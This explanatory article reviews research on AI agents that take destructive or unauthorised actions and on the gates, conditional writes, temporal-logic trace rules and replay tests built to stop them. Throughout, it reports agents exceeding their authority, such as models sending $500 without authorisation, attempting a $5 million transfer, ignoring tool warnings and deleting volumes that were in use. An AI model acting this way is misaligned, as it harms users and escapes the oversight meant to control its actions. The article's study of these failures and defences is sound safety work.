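The last outcome is rare but especially harmful, because the user has no reason to look for damage. Sometimes the agent noticed the problem too late. Seven models cancelled a user's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. The contradiction was in the request, so they could have found it without another query. In other runs the agent noticed the problem in time and went ahead anyway. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a tool for verifying a payment was missing, then sent $500 without authorisation. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough.

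In 97 of the pairs, the reason to stop appeared only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures in this group, a tool had already returned the warning and the agent carried on, so at most about a quarter of them can be due to not looking. Requiring a query before each deletion wouldn't stop an agent that ignores the result.

The proportion might differ on a live system. In the benchmark, the agent can find each warning with the tools provided, often while doing the task. Nothing in the PocketOS agent's task would have led it to look at the volume.

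The models also declined about as often when the task called for a write (63.0%) as when it called only for a report (62.0%). An agent that weighed the value of checking would decline more often before a write, because a wrong payment is usually harder to correct than a wrong report.

The models in this study have also been superseded, and its results give little reason to assume that their successors are safer. Between generations, Claude and Gemini models improved at holding back by 13 and 22 percentage points, but GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks and worse at holding back. The exact scores are also less certain because each model attempted each task once, another model judged the replies, and a program generated the tasks. However, three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs, and each found at least 94% well designed.

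### Scores that favour going ahead

Part of the reason may be how developers measure success. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that common benchmarks encourage agents to proceed without the facts or permission they need. In AgentBench's database tasks, for example, the score depends on the final state of the tables, so an agent that correctly guesses which record to change scores the same as one that looked it up. In WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites, extra checks can use up the permitted steps and leave the agent with no credit. They also cite Kapoor and colleagues' observation that graders for web agents give zero both to an agent that declines a task and to one that leaks the user's credit card details.

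Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian trace the same incentive to human raters, who tend to prefer confident answers during training, and to companies that judge their agents by how many tasks they complete. This explanation is plausible and fits the AgentAbstain finding that models good at completing tasks are no better at declining them. But the experiments in *Designing for Doubt* test a way of blocking unjustified actions, so they don't show that different scoring would produce more careful agents.

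The paper divides the reasons to pause into three kinds. If the agent lacks a detail that the call requires, it should ask for that detail. If it can't confirm a fact it relies on, it should run one limited check. If it has no permission for a consequential step, it should state the consequences and request approval. The PocketOS agent had every detail its call required, but it hadn't confirmed what it was relying on and didn't have permission.

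A benchmark that simply rewarded pausing would encourage needless questions. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes Ask2Decide, a test that can detect both needless questions and failures to ask. An agent receives a planning problem with some facts missing and can question a simulated person who knows them. A program calculates how much worse the agent's plan could be without each fact. Some missing facts don't affect the best plan, so the agent gains nothing by asking about them. The researchers also give agents all the facts and compare the resulting plans, which shows whether a bad plan came from failing to ask or from failing to solve the problem even with the facts.

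## Holding an action back until it has been checked

An agent that has ignored one warning may ignore another. But the language model only proposes each action, and other software carries it out, so a developer can put a gate between the two. A gate is a program that holds back a proposed action until stated conditions are met. Before allowing a deletion, the gate might query the storage volume directly, have a second model review the call, or ask a person. Some gates also enforce rules about the order of an agent's steps.

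A gate works only if the agent has no way around it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 77 of them, restrictions on the agent's built-in file tools didn't apply to ordinary shell commands, so an agent that couldn't delete a file with those tools could delete it with a shell command. A gate on Cursor's file tools would likewise have missed the PocketOS deletion, because the delete call went to Railway's servers, which were the only place it had to pass through.

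### Which steps to hold back

Holding back every step would slow the agent down, so most gates cover only writes. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives statistical evidence for this choice from τ-bench, where agents serve simulated customers of an airline or an online shop and can change bookings or orders in a database. Only 14 to 18% of the agents' steps were writes.

Cuadron and colleagues counted the reads and writes in each run and compared each count with that of a successful run of the same task. They then estimated how much each extra or missing step reduced the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

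| Model | Airline: one write | Airline: one read | Shop: one write | Shop: one read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 4% | 65% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 91% | 11% | 55% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 19% | 92% | 9% |

The paper's results table gives 96% for the airline and 92% for the shop, but its abstract reverses them. If Claude had an 80% chance of completing an airline task, one extra or missing write would lower it to about 14%, while one extra or missing read would lower it to 76%.

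Part of this difference comes from how τ-bench scores runs. It compares the final database with the one that the correct writes would produce, so an extra or missing write usually fails the run by itself, while extra reads leave the database unchanged. The result also doesn't show that reads are unimportant. If an agent skips a read and makes an unnecessary write as a result, the analysis attributes most of the failure to the write. And an agent that cancels the wrong booking still makes the right number of writes, so the error doesn't appear in the count.

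The case for gating writes doesn't depend on these percentages, because an agent can damage a database only by writing to it. A gate on writes therefore covers every damaging step, whatever mistake led to it.

SABER's gate uses a second model to describe each proposed write in plain language and ask the customer to confirm it. This model also reminds the agent of the relevant rules and removes old material from the conversation. On a corrected version of the airline tasks, Qwen3-Thinking's success rate rose from 58.5% to 78.2%, Claude's from 72.1% to 80.3%, and GPT-5's from 78.9% to 82.0%. Gains on the shop tasks were smaller, and Claude's success rate fell from 82.3% to 81.0%.

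In a separate comparison with Qwen3-Thinking, reminders raised success on the airline tasks from 58.0% to 68.0%, confirmations raised it to 68.7%, and using both raised it to 78.7%. On the shop tasks, either one alone brought success to about 81%, but using both brought it to only 77.7%.

Another language model played the customer, with instructions setting out what the customer wanted. Confirmation would probably help less with real customers, who may be less clear about what they want and can tire of answering. Once the customer has responded, SABER runs the agent's next action without asking again, which prevents endless loops but can let a revised write through unconfirmed.

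### A second agent that looks before each write

In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) use a second agent that can look things up itself. They first audited 60 failed runs by GPT-5-mini, half in AppWorld and half in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. They sorted the runs by whether GPT-5-mini had the information it needed when it went wrong.

| Cause of failure | AppWorld | ALFWorld |
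|---|---|---|
| The agent never obtained the information | 11 | 8 |
| The agent had the information but overlooked it | 10 | 20 |
| Something else | 9 | 2 |

The 20 is probably too high, because the script that sorted the ALFWorld runs counted information as overlooked if the agent had seen the objects it needed but then failed at almost any later stage, such as picking one up. Claude Opus 4.6 sorted the AppWorld runs. Even so, the audit and AgentAbstain both indicate that many failures would remain if agents read more.

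When the main agent proposes a write, ACCORD's second agent reads the user's request, the trace so far and the proposed call. It looks for relevant facts already in the trace, makes read-only queries for any that are missing, and approves or rejects the write. After a rejection, the main agent receives the evidence and proposes a new action. For example, if a user asks for the items on an emailed checklist and the shopping cart already holds three other items, the second agent would find them by querying the cart, before the main agent orders them along with the rest.

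ACCORD also adds two instructions to the main agent's prompt, one to explore the environment before starting and one to inspect content instead of guessing it. The table shows the share of AppWorld tasks that GPT-5-mini completed.

| Setup | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 63.7% | 42.0% |
| With the instruction to inspect content | 69.6% | 54.2% |
| With both instructions | 72.0% | 60.4% |
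| With both instructions and the second agent | 78.0% | 62.6% |

On the harder tasks, the instructions added 18.4 of the 20.6 points gained, and the second agent added the other 2.2, or about nine of the 417 tasks. On the standard tasks, the second agent added 6.0 of the 14.3 points gained. Jiang and colleagues didn't test the second agent without the instructions, so it might achieve much of the gain by itself. But the instructions take almost no effort to add, while the second agent needs extra queries and model calls for every write, so a developer should try the instructions first.

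A model that reconsiders a proposed action still needs to check the environment. When GPT-5-mini reviewed and refined its own proposed writes, its score on the harder tasks fell to 40.1%. It often rejected good actions because of unchecked assumptions about the environment.

These scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how well the second agent would prevent a rare but disastrous write. It would give "data-old" weak protection, because it is told to approve a write if it can't tell whether the write is correct, and after a set number of rejections the write goes through anyway. Those defaults keep a shopping task moving, but a check on irreversible steps should refer any unresolved doubt to a person.

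### Checking a command without a model

Software can find some mistakes without using a model. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a checker that examines shell commands before they run, usually in under three milliseconds. It checks that the command is well formed, that the program it names is installed, and that the program's help text lists the options used. Althoubi assembled 9,930 commands for 482 programs, and a fifth of the commands were valid. The checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones.

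Every false alarm came from the options check, when the checker failed to find a real option in the help text. The other two checks caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. When the checker skipped one ambiguous type of option, false alarms fell to 7.0% and it missed no additional errors.

Four in five test commands were invalid, and a working agent would probably make far fewer errors. If one command in 100 were invalid, a 10% false-alarm rate would make about ten of every eleven alarms false. Althoubi's proposed gate therefore makes sense, because it blocks a command that fails either of the two exact checks but only warns about a suspicious option. It is unclear how often the gate would help, because Althoubi created the errors by altering valid commands. All 42 commands in a small sample from a real Claude model were valid.

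This kind of checker doesn't catch a command that is valid but wrong, so it would have let the PocketOS delete call through.

Althoubi also tested edits to program files. An agent can specify an edit by line number or by quoting the text to replace. If someone adds a line near the top of the file after the agent has read it, every line number below is off by one. In the tests, edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of files after a one-line shift, without any error message. Edits that quoted the exact text never changed the wrong place, provided the editing program rejected quotes that matched more than one place. If the text wasn't there, the edit failed, and the agent could read the file again.

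### When a check goes out of date

A check is stale if its result was true when read but may have changed before the action. For example, line numbers that were correct when an agent read a file may be wrong by the time it acts on them. Security engineers call the interval between the check and the action "time of check to time of use", and *Mind the Gap* (2025) examines it in agents built on language models. The interval can be long by the standards of software, since these agents may reason for minutes between a read and a write or wait hours for a person's reply.

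If relevant changes happen independently at an average rate *r*, the chance of at least one within time *t* is

1 − e^(−*rt*)

Suppose the agent finds that no service uses a volume, and that changes that would make this finding false happen at a rate of 0.01 per minute.

| Time between the check and the deletion | Chance that the result is out of date |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.02% |
| 10 minutes | 9.5% |
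| 1 hour | 45% |
| 4 hours | 91% |

An old volume would probably change much less often, but the agent can still reduce the risk by checking it again just before acting. This shortens the time between the check and the action. Eliminating that gap requires a conditional write, a single operation that makes a change only if a stated condition holds at that moment. The database or cloud service has to provide this operation, because another program can always act between two separate calls. *Mind the Gap* proposes merging the check and the action into one tool. That removes the agent's thinking time from the gap, but the service must still treat the two steps as a single operation to eliminate it.

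*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared these remedies on a PostgreSQL database, using 16 operations such as deleting an unused file and granting someone access. Another program changed the data at the worst possible moment. Some changes made the agent's write unsafe, while others, such as an update to an audit field, were harmless.

| Method | Unsafe writes, as a share of all attempts | Harmless changes that blocked the write |
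|---|---|---|
| Write without reading again | 45.5% | 0% |
| Read again, then write | 45.5% | 0% |
| Write only if the record's version number is unchanged | 0% | 80% |
| Write only if the stated safety conditions still hold | 0% | 0% |

Reading again didn't help here because the other program always made its change after the second read. When changes came at random times, reading again left at most 0.2% of writes unsafe. Without it, the figure reached 66.0% in one busy setting. A second read is therefore a good precaution when a service offers no conditional writes.

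A version number check blocks a write after any change to the record, so it also blocks many writes that would have been safe. The software should take the version number from its own log of what the agent read. When three small open models supplied the number themselves, they sometimes gave the wrong one, and 4.9% of attempts ended in an unsafe write.

Stating the safety conditions works better, but only if someone has listed the right ones. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards that their conditions left out, and the unsafe write went through every time. In one, a new job starts to rely on a file after the agent has found that nothing uses it, as could happen with "data-old". Adding "no job refers to this file" to the condition prevented the deletion if the database had already recorded the new job. If the database was still recording the job when the deletion began, the deletion went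 through in all 100 trials. A lock fixed this by making the deletion wait until the database had finished recording the job.

A gate should also give the reason it blocked a write. Four small open models retried the same unsafe write in 48.2% of cases when the message gave only the fact that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the data. They retried it in 1.6% of cases when the message gave the failed condition and its current value.

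Agents also mishandle information that comes with an expiry time. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 33 tasks where a tool returns something that the agent must use before it expires, copy exactly, or both. In one task, the agent receives three download links with different lifetimes and should start with the one that expires soonest. Submitting a write with an outdated version tag also counts as a failure.

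Claude Opus 4.6 did best, succeeding in 77.8% of attempts. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5 succeeded in 70.7%, GPT-5.1 in 48.5% and GPT-5.2 in about 75%. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Telling GPT-5.1 what kind of mistake it had made helped little. It succeeded in 8 of 42 second attempts with the hint, compared with 6 without it, and the hint didn't help with timing mistakes.

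The scores combine timing with exact copying, so they don't measure staleness alone. ContractBench is also more forgiving than a live system in one respect, because its servers reject anything expired. A cloud provider won't reject a deletion just because the agent last looked at the volume an hour ago, unless someone has built that condition into the call.

### Dry runs, copies and approvals

A gate can require precautions besides a check, and these protect "data-old" against different mistakes. A dry run reports what a command would change without changing it. A snapshot saves the current state so that someone can restore it later. A confirmation request leaves the decision to a person.

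| Mistake | Dry run | Copy stored elsewhere | Asking the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent names the wrong volume | Reveals it, if someone reads the report | Saves the data | Helps if the request identifies the volume clearly |
| A live service uses the volume | Helps only if the report lists affected services | Saves the data, but the service still goes down | Helps if the owner knows about the service |
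| A service starts using the volume after the check | No help | Saves only what was there when the copy was made | No help |

A dry run is safe only if, unlike the Prisma command, it changes nothing. A snapshot protects even against mistakes nobody thought to check for, but only if someone notices the loss while the copy still exists. Althoubi points out that a system which restores a snapshot automatically after an error won't do so after a mistake that raises no error.

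YoloFS, a file system by Zhong and colleagues, keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's original files until the user accepts them. It also takes snapshots as the agent works, so the agent can see which files a command changed and reverse the changes. Agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other 3, the agents took the changes to be part of the job, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%) and interrupted the user less.

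This improves on an ordinary approval request because the user reviews effects instead of commands. A request to run "cargo build", which compiles a program, looks harmless even if a malicious component will use it to read the user's passwords. The agent may not notice the damage either. It carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the reports that described its reaction. Of the reports that made clear whether the harm was recoverable, 40% described permanent losses, though people are more likely to publish reports of serious losses than minor ones.

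YoloFS covers only files on the user's own computer, so a call to a cloud provider would still take effect at once. Restoring a snapshot also can't make a leaked password secret again.

A person may know things the agent can't look up, such as that the finance team will need a volume in January. But people stop reading requests when nearly all of them are harmless. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. It didn't tell the testers which behaviour it was measuring.

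Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. With the earlier figures for "data-old", a perfect check is worth 5.0. A reviewer who never rejects a good deletion is worth 0.68 if they catch 13.6% of bad ones, and 0.25 if they catch 5%.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Those who had already seen 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers, so fatigue may explain only part of the decline. Anthropic was arguing for replacing most requests with its classifier, and the comparison doesn't count how often the classifier blocks safe commands. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these problems to explain easily. Anthropic nevertheless recommends that people review high-stakes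 changes to production systems themselves.

Such a review is more likely to work if requests are rare and informative. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may need correcting more often, but they also give the user more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval requests in current products show only a raw command on a single line. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that requests should also show whether the user could recover from the action, and add a stronger warning or a second confirmation if recovery would be difficult.

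Experienced users already seem to ration their attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than other users but also interrupted the agent more often.

For "data-old", the agent should finish its own checks and then ask the owner once. A useful request would state that no service is attached to the volume, when its contents last changed, where the copy is, and that the deletion is final, then ask whether anyone still needs the data. If the owner takes four hours to reply, the attachment check is stale, so the gate should run it again before sending the delete call, or make the deletion conditional on the result if the provider allows it.

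## Testing an execution trace for the right order

An agent can skip a check and still get a good result. Suppose it deletes two volumes without inspecting either, and by luck nothing was using them. The disk has more space and nobody has lost any data, so a test of the outcome alone would pass. The execution trace would show that the agent never inspected the volumes.

Agents often complete a task successfully without first reading everything the rules require. *PolicyGuide* (2026) examined successfully completed retail tasks under two systems meant to keep agents within a company's policy. A required earlier read was missing for 59 of 170 writes (34.7%) under one system and 80 of 169 (47.3%) under the other. Kovalenko and Redchych's stricter scoring of function calls would have missed these too, because it did not include what the agent had read first.

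### A language for order

A reviewer can check a few traces by eye, but checking thousands requires rules that a program can apply. Most such rules for agents are written in temporal logic, according to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026). The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed the best-known version, linear temporal logic, in 1977 for reasoning about programs. It combines "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→) with operators that refer to the rest of a sequence, and three of those operators are enough here.

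| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G *p* | *p* holds at this step and every later one |
| F *p* | *p* holds at this step or some later one |
| *p* W *q* | *p* holds at every step before the first *q*, or to the end if *q* never holds |

Pnueli's logic describes infinite sequences, so for agents' traces researchers use a variant that describes finite ones. In this variant, F *p* ("eventually *p*") fails if the trace ends without *p*.

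Researchers in process mining applied such formulas to people's work before anyone applied them to AI agents. They study event logs, which are the records a company's software keeps of each step in a process such as an insurance claim. In the 2000s, Maja Pesic and Wil van der Aalst introduced DECLARE, a language of rule templates for such processes. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) explains that, under the precedence template, B should occur only if A has occurred before. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) gives the formula as ¬B W A. Under the response template, G(A → F B), every A must eventually be followed by a B. In a ticket-booking example from *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020), a customer who has paid must eventually get a ticket.

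### Four rules for deleting a volume

Suppose an agent has to free space and finds two volumes, v1 and v2. Its trace has four calls:

1. inspect(v1) returns "unused"
2. inspect(v2) returns "in use"
3. delete(v1)
4. delete(v2)

The agent deleted v2 after learning that a service was using it. Whether a program notices depends on the rule.

The weakest sensible rule requires some inspection to come before some deletion, or F(inspect ∧ F delete). This is a poor rule even for its modest purpose, because it fails an agent that inspects both volumes and rightly deletes neither. DECLARE's precedence template avoids that problem. It gives an *order rule*, under which no deletion may come before the first inspection:

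¬delete W inspect

The trace passes because it begins with an inspection. It would also pass if the agent had never looked at v2.

A *same-volume rule* ties each deletion to an inspection of the volume in question. The symbol ∀*v* means "for every volume *v*":

∀*v* (¬delete(*v*) W inspect(*v*))

The trace still passes, since the agent inspected each volume before deleting it.

A *result rule* also takes account of what the inspection returned. Let clear(*v*) stand for an inspection of *v* that returned "unused":

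∀*v* (¬delete(*v*) W clear(*v*))

The agent may delete v1 from step 1 on, because clear(v1) holds at that step. It may never delete v2, because clear(v2) never holds, so deleting v2 at step 4 breaks the rule.

Now change the trace so that both volumes are unused at first, but the agent then connects one of them to the booking service:

1. inspect(v1) returns "unused"
2. inspect(v2) returns "unused"
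3. attach(v2, bookings)
4. delete(v1)
5. delete(v2)

This trace passes the result rule, although the agent has again deleted a volume in use. Catching the mistake takes a *no-change rule*, under which any write to a volume cancels earlier inspections of it. Let change(*v*) stand for any write to *v* except deleting it:

∀*v* ((¬delete(*v*) W clear(*v*)) ∧ G(change(*v*) → (¬delete(*v*) W clear(*v*))))

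The part before ∧ is the result rule. The part after it applies the same requirement again after every change. The trace fails because step 3 changes v2 and the agent deletes v2 at step 5 without inspecting it again.

If the agent inspects v2 twice and gets "unused" and then "in use", the older result still satisfies even this formula. Counting an "in use" result as a change prevents this.

DECLARE's alternate precedence template requires a new inspection before each deletion, but it doesn't give the same protection because it ignores which volume was inspected and what the inspection found. It rejects the original trace only because the agent made two deletions in a row. It would also reject a trace in which the agent inspected both volumes, found both unused and then deleted both. It would accept a trace in which the agent deleted v2 immediately after an inspection returned "in use".

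The rules also depend on an accurate record of timing. If an agent sends inspect(v2) and delete(v2) together, a list of calls may show the inspection first, even though the agent chose to delete before it saw any result. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) handles this by treating a call's result as unavailable until the tool returns it. A trace contains only the agent's own calls, so even the no-change rule can't detect that a colleague changed the volume after the agent inspected it.

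### Refusing a call that breaks a rule

A program can also apply these rules during a run, before the agent makes each call. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents one such program, Agent-C, whose rules use five predicates.

| Predicate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Before | Every call of one kind has an earlier call of another kind |
| After | Every call of one kind has a later call of another kind |
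| Seq | A call of one kind occurs, and later a call of another kind |
| Forall | Every call of one kind meets a condition |
| Exists | At least one call of one kind meets a condition |

The result rule for volumes would look like this:

Before(delete(volume = *a*), True, *i*: inspect(volume = *b*), *a* == *b* && output(*i*) == "unused")

The later call, the deletion, comes first in the formula. "True" makes the rule apply to every deletion, and the final condition requires that an earlier inspection of the same volume returned "unused".

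Each predicate relates at most two calls, so the no-change rule, which involves an inspection, a write and a deletion, can't be translated directly. But Agent-C's rules can also refer to the current state of the system. A developer could require that the volume be unused when the agent proposes to delete it, and Agent-C would look this up itself. The lookup would account for any change the agent has made since its inspection. It could still miss someone else attaching the volume between the lookup and the deletion, because Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the state.

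When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into first-order logic. A solver, a program that searches for ways to satisfy a set of formulas, checks whether any continuation could still obey the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With open models, it can regenerate from the start of the call, but with commercial models it must resend the whole prompt. After a set number of failures, Agent-C gives the model an error message.

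Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench's customer-service tasks, 115 for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The table shows the share of runs that obeyed the rules and the share that both obeyed them and completed the task.

| Model and setting | Obeyed the rules: alone | With Agent-C | Also completed the task: alone | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
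| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

The 100% figures confirm that the gate works as designed, which is expected because Agent-C refuses every call that would break a rule. They don't show that the rules were right. The gains in completed tasks are more informative, since blocking calls could easily have made the agents less useful. But those gains are partly due to how completion was defined, because an agent that finished the job but broke a rule counted as failing.

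In another test, simulated customers asked for forbidden things, such as details of someone else's order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in five of the 17 shop cases (29.4%) without Agent-C and in none with it. The researchers had listed the harmful actions separately for each case, so this result depends less on how the rules themselves define success. On ordinary tasks, Agent-C made Qwen3-32B about 44% slower.

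### A score for partial compliance

Agent-C either allows a call or refuses it. AgentLTL, which Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, introduced, can also give a finished trace a score between 0 and 1. Each rule has a weight, and

score = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all the rules)

The score can also serve as a training reward, where partial credit is useful, but it can be misleading for an irreversible step. If the four volume rules had equal weights, the agent that attached v2 to the booking service and then deleted v2 would score 0.75, because it broke only the no-change rule. If an agent breaks a rule about a deletion, a reviewer should treat that as a failure regardless of the total score.

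AgentLTL has the operators of linear temporal logic, the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists", and a set of built-in predicates. Its Before predicate is weaker than Agent-C's predicate of the same name. It compares only the first call to one tool with the first call to another, so it passes the original faulty trace, and it fails any trace in which either call is missing. Another built-in predicate tests whether a call returned a given result, but the call can be anywhere in the trace, even after the deletion, so a developer has to write a custom predicate for the result rule.

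A gate can enforce a rule in the middle of a run only if a partial trace can break the rule permanently. Elkoussy and Perez call such a partial trace a bad prefix. All four volume rules have bad prefixes, because nothing the agent does later can make up for deleting a volume it hadn't inspected. A rule that the agent must list the remaining volumes after each deletion has none, since the agent could always make that call later. AgentLTL therefore tests this rule only after the run ends. Agent-C tests it when the agent tries to finish, and ends the run with an error if the call is still missing.

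Elkoussy and Perez tested enforcement on seven models, with 360 runs per model in each setting. The tasks used simple arithmetic tools with names like "tool_a", and a correct solution took two to 50 calls. Under *block-and-warn*, AgentLTL blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the model, but let the call through if the model immediately repeated it unchanged. Under *forced termination*, which the paper calls soft-block, AgentLTL ended the run after three violations of the same rule. Each cell below gives the average compliance score, then the share of correct answers.

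| Model | No enforcement | Block-and-warn | Forced termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 / 0.325 | 0.717 / 0.300 | 0.623 / 0.275 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 / 0.508 | 0.961 / 0.911 | 0.877 / 0.500 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 / 0.433 | 0.829 / 0.403 | 0.799 / 0.419 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 / 0.556 | 0.867 / 0.786 | 0.530 / 0.325 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 / 0.989 | 0.896 / 0.842 | 0.937 / 0.911 |
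| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 / 0.944 | 0.823 / 0.711 | 0.739 / 0.644 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 / 0.828 | 0.891 / 0.767 | 0.724 / 0.597 |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models. It also raised accuracy by an average of 1.9 percentage points, but only because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash made large gains. The other five models gave fewer correct answers. The paper describes forced termination as the worst setting for four models, but its figures show that setting with the lowest compliance for three models and the lowest accuracy for five.

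The lost accuracy suggests that the rules were stricter than the tasks required. A program had derived the rules, including the full order of calls, from one correct solution. Without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94% of the questions correctly but passed only 15% of the checks on that overall order. Elkoussy and Perez think many of these violations were shortcuts, such as sending calls together instead of one at a time. Such shortcuts may be harmless with arithmetic tools, and a gate that forbids them can make a capable model less accurate.

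Neither block-and-warn nor forced termination suits a deletion. With block-and-warn, an agent that insisted on a blocked call could still delete the volume, though models insisted after only about 1% of warnings about the order of calls. Forced termination can leave a job half done, as Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge, for instance with a service stopped and nobody to restart it. A safer gate would block the deletion every time and refer it to a person.

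### Allowing any order that works

SafeActBench, the benchmark in *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026), accepts any order in which the agent has the necessary evidence before each action, and it gives no partial credit. It has 656 cases in six fields, including customer service and healthcare. In one example, an agent has to refund a duplicate charge. Looking up a different charge for the same amount doesn't count as evidence, just as inspecting v1 doesn't provide evidence about v2.

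The test covered five models, each with two sets of supporting software. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 67.2% of cases. In cases that called for a single action, agents acted before they had all the required evidence in 37 to 67% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the combination. When agents gathered all the evidence first, nine of the ten combinations succeeded at least 93% of the time.

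AgentAbstain found a different pattern. In most of its failures where the reason to stop appeared during the task, a tool had already returned the warning. One likely reason for the difference is that SafeActBench requires agents to gather more information. Its single-action cases need an average of 6.5 specific reads, and the agent has to work out for itself which ones to make.

An agent that deletes no volumes satisfies all four volume rules, even if it never looked at anything. SafeActBench, by Lin and colleagues, therefore also includes 175 cases in which the agent should not act but must first establish why. Agents stopped too early in 22 to 63% of those runs.

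People checked 300 of the scoring program's verdicts on whether the evidence supported an action. The program had wrongly accepted three of 150 and wrongly rejected two of 150.

### Whether the result made a difference

An agent that inspects v1, gets "unused" and deletes it satisfies every rule above. It might still have deleted v1 if the inspection had returned "in use". Lin and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method: a trace shows what information the agent had, but can't establish what the model relied on. To find out, a tester can change the result of the check and see whether the agent still commits:

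1. Collect runs in which the agent inspected a volume, learned that it was unused and deleted it.
2. In a copy of the system, restore the state from just before the inspection.
3. Attach a service to the volume, repeat the inspection so that it returns "in use", and let the agent continue.
4. Restore the same state again, leave the volume unused, and let the agent continue from the original result.
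5. Compare how often the agent sends the delete call in the two versions.

The tester should change the volume itself, not just the text of one result. Otherwise a second query might return "unused", and the test would measure how the agent handles a contradiction. The restored state also has to be right. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) repeats every recorded action and confirms each result matches the original exactly before changing anything.

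Step 4 is necessary because language models choose partly at random, so an agent may act differently on a second attempt even when nothing has changed. Canale and Soulis include a similar control, which they call a placebo, when they measure whether a corrected action makes a failed run succeed. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) also compares its interventions with sampling the agent's decision again. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a tool that automates some of this work by altering what MCP tools return, one fault at a time, and rerunning the agent.

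Suppose a tester replays 50 runs from different tasks, each once with the volume unused and once with it in use. The agent deletes the volume 46 times when it is unused and 6 times when it is in use. The inspection result clearly affects what the agent does, but the agent still ignores 12% of warnings. With only 50 warnings, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 6% to 24%. By the earlier figures for "data-old", ignoring 12% of warnings lowers the value of a perfect check from 5.0 to 4.4.

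If the agent never deleted a live volume in 50 replays, its true deletion rate could still be as high as about 7%. Bringing that upper limit below 1% would take about 380 replays with no deletions. The replays would have to come from runs on different tasks, because the result from one run might be peculiar to its task.

Lin and colleagues ran a related experiment, using new runs instead of restored ones. They took 43 cases that called for a single action and made one decisive record unavailable. Agents built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash acted 37 to 45 percentage points less often than before, but each still acted in 20 to 23 of the 43 cases. The sample is small, so 23 of 43 is compatible with a true rate from 39% to 67%. For 22 of the cases, the researchers also made a version in which the record ruled the action out, which reduced action by 55 to 70 points.

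The agents therefore responded to evidence, but they often acted even when a record was missing. Oddly, they became more cautious when the requester assured them that the missing record had been checked and was satisfactory, acting in only 6 to 10 of the 43 cases.

### Who writes the rules

A benchmark can derive its rules from a known solution, but Elkoussy and Perez point out that in a company, people who know the work have to write them. A language model can help put the rules into formal notation. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn the online shop's written policy into Agent-C rules. With these rules, Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of the shop tasks, the same as with the handwritten ones. But the policy already stated which checks to make.

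A tester can check a set of rules by planting faults and counting how many the rules catch. Software engineers call this mutation testing, and *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) applies it to systems of several agents, for instance by removing a restriction on a tool. For the volume rules, a tester could start with a good trace and remove an inspection, swap the volume's name, change "unused" to "in use", or insert a write before the deletion. If the rules accept any of these altered traces, they need work.

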